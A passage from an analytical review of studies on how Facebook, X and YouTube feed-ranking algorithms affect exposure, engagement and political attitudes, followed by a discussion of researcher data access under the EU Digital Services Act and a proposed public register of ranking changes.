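During the experiment, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its feed to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argue that the changes altered the control condition, because people who kept the algorithmic feed no longer had Facebook's usual one.

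Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using Facebook's dataset of widely shared links, which Fraxanet and colleagues had also used. Untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, a period that overlaps 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which the table shows as 68.8% more in the chronological feed. They conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of this difference.

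A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the algorithmic feed averages 59. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% on 51 of the 91 days and didn't affect the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed would have averaged 68 without them, and the gap would have been 32% instead of 41%. If the cut had applied on all 91 days, the gap without it would still have been 22%. On these figures, the chronological feed would have contained more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic feed even without the emergency changes.

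The 24% drop is a before-and-after estimate from one platform, with election day as its start date. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation may have affected it. A surge before the vote would exaggerate the drop, while a surge of false fraud claims afterwards would hide part of it. The two studies define "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources with at least two misinformation reports.

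The calculation also assumes that the emergency changes did not affect the chronological feed. This holds for demotions, which only move posts down the algorithmic feed. But if Facebook removed a false post or made it harder to reshare, people with either feed would have been less likely to see it. A cut of 24% in both feeds would leave the gap between them at 40.9%.

It isn't clear which kind of measure mattered more. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), another study from the Meta project, found no sign of a significant change in the feed's ordinary ranking during the election. It describes the emergency measures as content moderation decisions, including a "virality circuit breaker" to slow the spread of misinformation. Lazer told Northeastern Global News that Facebook had changed so many things that "we can't really say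 which one of them mattered".

### When the measures took effect

González-Bailón and colleagues also give different dates. They use public sources to identify one intensive period from 9 October to 10 December 2020 and another starting on 1 January 2021. The first covers about 63 of the experiment's 91 days, instead of 51.

Their data cover about a billion posts that US adults reshared at least once. Among posts with 100 or more reshares, the number that fact-checkers had rated false fell by about 90% between 1 July and 1 December, compared with about 30% for all posts. It was close to zero just before election day, when the drop found by Bagchi and colleagues begins. The results may differ because the studies counted different things. Individual users, rather than pages or groups, started 89% of the widely reshared false posts. Most users' posts contain no link, so a study of links to news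 outlets would miss them.

Facebook relaxed the measures in December and tightened them again in January, so researchers can look for a reversal. The table shows the average number of reshares for posts reshared at least 100 times.

| Period | Posts rated false | All posts |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 October | 770 | 951 |
| 9 October to 10 December (intensive) | 495 | 928 |
| 10 December to 1 January | 572 | 885 |
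| From 1 January (intensive) | 534 | 798 |

Relative to all posts, the average for false posts fell by 34% when the first intensive period began and rose by 21% when it ended. We would expect both changes if the measures worked. In January, however, the average fell by 7% for false posts and by 10% for all posts, so there is no sign of a second effect. The last row is hard to interpret because the data end on 1 February, which gave posts from January less time to spread.

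Bandy and Diakopoulos (2023), in *Facebook's news feed algorithm and the 2020 US election*, studied one of the measures, a change after the election meant to make credible news more visible. Referrals, the visits that Facebook sent to news sites, fell for both high-quality and low-quality sources, and views of five prominent outlets hardly changed. González-Bailón and colleagues read these results as suggesting a minimal effect.

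Bagchi and colleagues consider their findings consistent with this, because they studied average views per article across more than a thousand sources. Both results could be right. If weekly views fell from 900 to 730 for trustworthy outlets and from 100 to 60 for untrustworthy ones, the untrustworthy share of views would fall by 24% even though both groups lost views. But strongly promoting credible news should have helped prominent outlets, and there is no sign that it did, though fading interest in the election could have cancelled out such a gain.

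### What the experiment still shows

Guess and colleagues had written in their paper that the results might have differed if they had tested another alternative to Facebook's ranking. This caveat does not fully answer the objection from Bagchi and colleagues, which is about the feed that people were moved from.

Because users were randomly assigned to feeds and both groups lived through the same election and emergency changes, the difference between the groups is still a valid estimate for those 91 days. It compares the chronological feed with the average of the algorithmic feeds Facebook ran during that time. The emergency changes do weaken any claim about Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month.

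Researchers could use the experiment's own data to test how much the changes mattered. If the changes worked as in the calculation above, the gap in untrustworthy content should have been about 32% before 3 November and 48% afterwards. A steady gap would suggest that the changes had little effect on the comparison.

The effect of Facebook's emergency measures on the attitude results is harder to judge. If the measures made the algorithmic feed less inflammatory than usual, people stood to benefit less from leaving it than at another time. The experiment can't rule out that Facebook's normal ranking increased polarisation. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the project's original papers explicitly mentioned the measures, so most readers had no reason to consider this possibility. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer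 (2025) reject the separate charge that such research gave industry partners control over how variables were coded.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's cooperation. Before it began, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

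For people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on had these effects, in standard deviations:

- Engagement with X: +0.14
- Conservative policy priorities: +0.11
- Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable: +0.08
- Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine: +0.12

For people who had been using the algorithmic feed, turning it off changed the overall index of political attitudes by only 0.02, with a 95% range of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. An effect equal and opposite to that of turning the feed on would have been −0.12, far outside that range. The difference between the effects of turning the feed on and off is therefore not just due to a sample too small to detect an effect.

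Each group's averages show the pattern more directly. The first column of figures is the average share of a person's policy priorities that matched those of Republicans.

| Feed before, then during the experiment | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Negative view of Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, then chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
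| Algorithmic, then algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Only the people who had the chronological feed throughout differ noticeably from the other groups. Seven weeks of the algorithm seem to have brought the second group roughly level with people who were already using it. This comparison is suggestive at best, because people had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often college-educated and more likely to use X for hard news. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

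The researchers asked some participants to record the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the other, while posts from political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common.

People whom the researchers switched to the algorithmic feed also began following more conservative activists (+0.18 standard deviations), while those switched to the chronological feed did not unfollow the ones they already followed. The new follows changed what appeared in the chronological feed too. Among people who started with the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithm ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed, a difference that was absent before the experiment.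 The 60% figure is imprecise because only 599 people recorded their feeds at the end, and most of them had probably started with the algorithmic feed.

Neither switch changed affective polarisation, which matches the Facebook result. This makes it a little less likely that the emergency changes explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on polarisation, although X is a different platform and might also have made unannounced changes.

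### Introducing a feed and removing it

Suppose that 10 of every 100 posts in someone's chronological feed come from activists, and that the algorithmic feed raises this to 16 by adding posts from strangers. After two months, the person has followed some of these strangers, so a chronological feed would now contain 14 activist posts per 100. Turning the algorithm on added 6 activist posts per 100, but turning it off removes only 2. A researcher who studied only the removal would find a third of the original effect, even with perfect data.

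Opinions can persist in the same way. A person who has been persuaded by a post doesn't change back when the post disappears.

Guess and colleagues studied the effect of removing algorithmic feeds from people who had used them for years and had built up their friends, groups and followed pages under them. The absence of an effect on attitudes is good evidence about what happens when such people switch to a chronological feed for three months, but we can infer little from it about how Facebook's ranking affected politics when the company first introduced it.

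The same distinction applies to natural experiments. Twitter's switch in March 2016 introduced much more ranking, while Australia's planned choice of feed will remove recommendations for people who take it up. If Australian users' opinions don't change, that will not contradict a study that found an effect of introducing an algorithm. A ban also removes access to the accounts people follow. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this may be why a 2018 experiment in which people deactivated Facebook reduced political polarisation, whereas switching to a chronological feed did not.

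The difference between the two effects depends on how long a user's past viewing keeps influencing the platform's recommendations. In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues trained YouTube bots on the histories of people who watched a lot of far-right material, then had the bots watch mostly moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the bot had first watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still recommended a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

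A person who stops watching one kind of video soon replaces the viewing history that the sidebar uses, but a list of followed accounts stays the same until its owner edits it. A removal should therefore undo more of the original effect on YouTube's sidebar than on X. The bots have no opinions, so they can't be used to test whether the same is true of opinions.

### How long a result stays true

Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bot experiments in early 2023, using viewing histories from October 2021 to December 2022. They conclude that the recommender had, if anything, a moderating influence. They limit this conclusion to the years after YouTube's 2019 demotion of borderline videos. The earlier system no longer exists, so nobody can run the bots on it. The bот results therefore don't rule out claims that YouTube promoted extreme videos in 2018.

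A result can also depend on the month studied. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated a chronological feed using data on Italian Twitter users from 2018 to 2022. Their model determines which politicians' and news outlets' posts each user sees, then how likely the user is to retweet them. They fitted it separately to each of 55 months, then reran each month with users seeing only posts from accounts they had retweeted the month before.

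On average, the chronological feed reduced engagement by 1.5 retweets per user per month, but engagement rose in about a third of the simulated runs. That proportion stayed at 33% to 35% whether 10% of users or all of them had the chronological feed. If the rises and falls were due to chance in the simulation, the proportion should have changed with the number of users who had the feed. Pisani and colleagues conclude that whether engagement rises or falls depends on the month, and that a chronological feed would have raised it in about a third of months.

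If that is right, short experiments could easily contradict each other. Two teams that each studied one randomly chosen month would find effects in opposite directions 44% of the time (2 × 1/3 × 2/3), no matter how many users they studied.

The exact proportion is doubtful. The model assumes that a chronological feed does not change how many posts people view, but people given one in the experiment by Guess and colleagues spent about 21% less time on the platforms. Allowing for fewer views would lower engagement in every month and could turn some of the increases into falls. Simulated users also never retweet an account they did not retweet the month before, so the model leaves out new follows, which seem to have mattered most on X. In March 2020, when Italy's lockdown began, the model did worse than assuming that every user would repeat the previous month's retweets.

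The simulation's other results did not depend on the month. When everyone used the chronological feed, users spread their retweets over more accounts in every run, and the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlapped more. An experiment on individuals can't measure that overlap because it is a property of the whole network. But the result is partly due to the model's design, in which the algorithmic feed shows people what similar users have retweeted.

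### Where the methods agree and where they clash

Randomised and natural experiments agree most clearly that feed ranking affects what people see and how they use a platform. Moving people to a chronological feed altered the content of Facebook and X feeds within weeks or months, and reactions to news fell sharply while Facebook was demoting it. Both methods find much smaller effects on attitudes. On X, they agree on the direction, since Serlin and Yorgason also found a small conservative shift among daily users after Elon Musk bought the company. The sizes of the shifts aren't comparable, because the sale changed much more than the feed.

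Another experiment in the Meta project removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. The University of Texas at Austin reports that content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, but political news as a whole fell by more than half. If news from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6% and all political news by 50%, the untrustworthy share would rise by about 39% (0.694 / 0.5 = 1.39). That would fit the finding by Fraxanet and colleagues that low-quality news sites gained a larger share of clicks in 2020, after Facebook seems to have stopped giving reshares extra weight. Both studies are therefore consistent with reshares spreading reliable news even more than unreliable news.

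The results for news on Twitter conflict. Dujeancourt and Garz found that German newspapers got more likes and retweets after the 2016 switch to a ranked timeline. In randomised experiments in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues found 58% fewer posts from news organisations in the algorithmic feed, and Wang and colleagues found 71% fewer news links. The natural experiment could still be right, because it covered a different country seven years earlier, before Twitter changed owners. It also measured reactions, which can rise if the algorithm shows a few popular articles to many people and hides the rest.

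A randomised experiment and a natural experiment can disagree because they studied different platforms or years, because one introduced the feed and the other removed it, or because they measured different outcomes. If they match on all of these, a disagreement suggests bias in the natural experiment, for example from a concurrent event.

Randomised experiments and natural experiments cannot replace each other. The randomised experiments on Facebook and X relied on volunteers, lasted three months at most, and gave the new feed to too few people to prompt a response from publishers. Shen's study of newspaper headlines could detect such a response, but it could not rule out a concurrent event as the cause, as random assignment of newspapers would have done.

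## What researchers are allowed to see

Natural and randomised experiments both need data that platforms control, so researchers often have to design their studies around the data they can get. Talaga and colleagues counted reactions because they lacked full view counts. The Neely Center's survey started too late to measure the effect of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Graham and Andrejevic had to infer a date for any change to X's ranking because X had not announced one.

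Researchers who want to study Meta's new limits for teenagers will face the same problems. The company agreed to default time limits and late-night restrictions for US teenagers in a legal settlement that still needed court approval in September 2026. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. Meta can compare its own logs from before and after the limits take effect, but outside researchers would have to recruit teenagers and start recording their use beforehand. The British government expects similar protections for UK users. If these arrive later than the US limits, British teenagers could serve as a comparison group until then.

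### Sources that have closed or shrunk

Until 2023, academics could collect tweets for free through Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software request data in bulk. This made it cheap to compare what people posted before and after an event, as Buntain and colleagues did with links to YouTube. According to Boutopoulou, Twitter withdrew free research access that year. The platform, now called X, charges for its API. Slashdot's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* quotes Duncan Allen of Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, as saying that academics must pay "hundreds of dollars a month".

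The charge makes it especially hard to collect a baseline. At $300 a month, a researcher who wanted two years of continuous records from before X's next ranking change would pay $7,200 without knowing whether X would ever make a change worth studying. Even the free API did not record which tweets appeared on whose screen, so it suited studies of posting and sharing better than studies of exposure.

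Meta's CrowdTangle let researchers collect public posts years after they appeared. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* reports that thousands of academic studies used it. But it allowed only 25,000 pages and groups per dashboard, so Zaman and colleagues studied a sample of those their donors followed. Its terms also forbade them to publish the full set of posts, which makes their results harder to check. CrowdTangle gave no information on the age or politics of the people who reacted to a post.

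The posts in Zaman and colleagues' study end in July 2023, so the study can't show whether pages published more about politics after Meta stopped demoting political content in January 2025. Researchers could have extended the data with a routine download from CrowdTangle, but Meta closed it in August 2024.

Meta's replacement, the Meta Content Library, is a searchable archive of public posts that includes view counts. Researchers can use it to see how many views a newspaper's posts received instead of inferring this from likes. They still can't see who viewed the posts, or which posts users saw instead when Facebook demoted the newspaper.

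Researchers have to apply to use the library, and such applications suit planned projects better than unexpected events. Democracy Reporting International (2025) found that most large platforms' application forms emphasise defined timelines and funding sources and ask for detailed methods, which may in effect exclude journalists. The Markup's journalists were already recording feeds in Georgia when Facebook allowed political ads there again. That study would have been hard to describe on a form in advance.

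Facebook's URL dataset, the source of Fraxanet and colleagues' view counts, let outsiders measure exposure to news across Facebook before and after a ranking change. But when Bagchi and colleagues wrote about it in September 2024, Facebook had not updated it since 2022. Researchers therefore can't use it to measure views of news in 2023, when reactions to news posts fell to their lowest level.

The dataset's omission of many US users, which came to light in 2021, could also have distorted estimates of how much a ranking change affected people. Suppose the missing users accounted for half of all news views, and a ranking change cut news views by 30% among the users in the dataset and by 10% among the missing ones. The dataset would show a fall of 30% when the true fall was 20%. A placebo test would not reveal the problem, because the same users would be missing on every date.

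In September 2026, a British taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). The European Union has tried to remove some of those barriers by law.

### Two routes under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population must give researchers data for studying "systemic risks". These include illegal content and harm to elections, children, public health and mental well-being (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Many studies of ranking changes would concern such risks. The Commission added Reddit to the list of platforms in August 2026, so a researcher repeating Moehring's study of the News tab could ask Reddit for data on which devices people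 use instead of inferring this from comments.

For public data, such as posts and their like counts, researchers apply directly to the platform under Article 40(12). They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need to study systemic risks (European Commission, 2025). Researchers at non-profit organisations can apply as well as those at universities, according to *Researchers’ access to data* by the Romanian regulator, ANCOM. The Act requires platforms to provide access "without undue delay" but sets no number of days.

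Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see, which could include records of what each user was shown. Applicants for this "vetted" access must also belong to a research organisation and commit to making their results available free of charge. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to check first whether public data would be enough.

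Researchers apply through an online portal that opened in October 2025. The Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base (usually Ireland), reviews the application and has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. The law firm Matheson notes that the coordinator can withdraw access at any time.

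Vetted access could solve one of the main problems with natural experiments, the lack of a baseline, by giving researchers the platform's logs from before the change. But applicants have to justify the period they request, and a study that uses placebo dates needs long stretches of data from times when the algorithm didn't change.

Comparing two platforms is harder still, because each requires a separate application. Bruns (2026) reports this in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, in notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. If each application had a 50% chance of success and the decisions were independent, researchers would get data from both platforms only a quarter of the time.

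Applicants also have to name the data they want without knowing exactly what a platform holds. The Act requires platforms to publish data catalogues, but Bruns calls those available so far "highly superficial". Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests, in which a company gives randomly chosen users a new feature. A test of the ranking change would remove much of the need for a natural experiment, though it would not show how creators respond to a full rollout.

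*Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, says the documentation for vetted data includes change logs. A researcher could learn from these that a platform had redefined a "view" in the same month it changed its ranking. The logs seem to describe changes to the data, so they need not mention the ranking change itself.

### What the law has produced so far

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, partly for giving researchers poor access to public data. X has since promised to give eligible researchers free access, screen their applications faster and stop banning them from collecting data automatically from its pages (scraping). The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives X six months from 16 July 2026 to make these changes. The Board for Digital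 Services, which represents the national coordinators, had judged the plan insufficient because its audit measures were weak.

Getting data through the courts has been slow. TooLongDidntRead's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* reports that Democracy Reporting International and a partner applied to X in April 2024 for data on political debate before Germany's federal election. X refused in November, and Democracy Reporting International sued in February 2025. The court ruled that X should have granted access, but X later refused to give the group data for research on Hungary's election. A Berlin court then ruled that the group should have sued in Ireland, but that ruling was overturned on appeal. In the ten months between the first application and the first lawsuit, users could have deleted posts that researchers would need for a baseline.

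In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also breached their duty to give researchers access to public data. It accepted binding commitments from Meta on 30 November 2026, but *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* mentions only reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions. The finding on data access therefore seems unresolved.

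The Commission also accepted commitments from TikTok on advertising but continued to investigate data access, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. In December 2025, Democracy Reporting International complained that TikTok restricted civil-society researchers to a "clean room", an online workspace that limits what they can analyse. It argued that the law entitles them to the same public data as academics, on the same terms.

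Vetted access had produced even less. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported the next day, in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that no researcher had yet obtained data. According to Bruns, coordinators had still not approved any application by mid-September.

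In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in detail the rejection of their team's request for TikTok data on how people made money from political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The researchers applied on the day the portal opened, before much of the official guidance existed, and learned the following February that they had failed five of the seven criteria. They had not justified the data and time frames well enough, and they had failed to prove that they were university researchers because their documents were in a language the Irish regulator does not accept.

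Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A small team that notices a ranking change and wants to study it quickly will rarely have that help ready.

### Other ways to get data

Researchers can avoid some of these delays by getting data from users, working with a company or running their own feed. The table compares the main options.

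| Method | What it can record | Main costs | Dependence on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Users' own records, including from before the study | Recruiting people and helping them export files | The company controls what the export contains |
| Browser extension | Posts on screen after people install it | Paying participants and maintaining software | The company can redesign its pages or forbid collection |
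| Company partnership | Internal logs and random assignment | Negotiation and loss of independence | The company decides what to share and test |
| Experiment on an open platform | Posts supplied by the researcher's own feed | Building the feed and finding users | Low, as long as the platform stays open |

Data donation is the only one of these methods that lets outsiders recover an individual's history without the company's internal logs. However, donors differ from other users, and the method can still require the company's permission. Zaman and colleagues collected lists of followed pages through a Facebook app, which Facebook approved only after they justified each type of data they wanted. They then needed Meta's CrowdTangle to get the posts, so Meta could have stopped the study at either stage.

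A browser extension can record and change what appears on the screen without the company's help, as Wang and colleagues' extension did on Twitter. However, researchers have to recruit people before the event, and the extension misses whatever they view in a phone app. Platforms' terms can also forbid this kind of collection, which is why X's promise to permit scraping matters.

Partnerships allow much more precise experiments. Luo and colleagues could study an adjustment to one step of the ranking process and trace how it altered what the recommender learned about users, neither of which an outsider could do. But a company can refuse to test anything that might embarrass it, and it can change its ranking during the study, as Facebook did in 2020. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company that knows it is under study could change its algorithm to improve its public image.

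A company can provide data without controlling the findings. Bagchi and colleagues obtained the URL dataset through an agreement with Meta, which did not fund or review their criticism of the Facebook experiment.

On Bluesky, researchers can build their own feeds. They could randomly assign volunteers to a chronological version or one ranked by predicted likes, and log every post each version supplied. Because they control the software, they would know what changed and when. They might not know which posts people looked at, and some volunteers might spend most of their time in other feeds. Such an experiment can test general ideas about ranking, but it can't show what Facebook's or TikTok's recommender does. People who choose a small network and volunteer for an experimental feed may also respond differently from most users of larger platforms.

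### A register of ranking changes

None of these methods gives outsiders a complete list of when a large platform changed its ranking. Bagchi and colleagues note that the academics behind the 2020 Facebook experiment registered their plans in advance, while platforms don't register even major changes to their algorithms. The timing and exact effects of most of Facebook's emergency changes are still not public. Bagchi and colleagues call for platforms to disclose major changes consistently.

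To be useful for natural experiments, each entry in such a register would need to state when the change began, when it reached everyone and whether the platform later withdrew it. It should also list the countries and devices affected, and the kinds of post the platform expected to gain or lose views. Platforms make too many changes to describe them all in detail; YouTube alone reported hundreds in a year. A regulator could therefore require an entry only when the platform's own tests show an effect above some threshold, such as a 5% change in views of any major type of content.

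Companies can object that a register would help people game the ranking. If a platform disclosed that it had begun demoting posts that beg for comments, spammers would try another trick. This is a good reason to delay publishing the details. A platform could file the entry with a regulator on the day of the change and publish it six months later. Researchers would then learn of the change too late to survey people beforehand, but they could still analyse any existing logs or panel data.

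A register of ranking changes would contain no personal data, so privacy is a much weaker objection to it than to sharing users' records. During the debate over the EU's rules, platforms argued that researchers might handle sensitive data negligently, although Bruns notes that the same companies sell such data.

Trade secrets are a more reasonable concern, because a competitor could learn from the exact weights in a ranking formula. Regulators already have to consider confidentiality when they assess requests for vetted access, according to Matheson's article on Mondaq. But the date and a short description of an algorithm change reveal much less than the formula, and X has published parts of its recommendation code.

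A register of algorithm changes would help most with dating them. Talaga and colleagues could have started from the dates of major changes and tested whether reactions moved in the expected direction, instead of finding breaks in the data and then matching announcements to them. Entries for staged rollouts would also identify comparison groups. If a complete register had no entry for X in July 2024, it would be less likely that the platform deliberately changed its algorithm in Musk's favour that month.

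Researchers would need some assurance that the register was complete. According to Peers, the Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits and explain their algorithms to regulators. An auditor could compare the register with the company's internal record of software releases.

A long register of changes would produce as many chance matches as Facebook's announcements did, so researchers would have to choose which changes to test and which outcomes to measure before looking at the data.

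Even a perfect register of algorithm changes would not show what appeared in anyone's feed or who left the platform. With the register alone, researchers also could not separate the effects of two changes made on the same day, or the effect of a ranking change from that of an election held at the same time.
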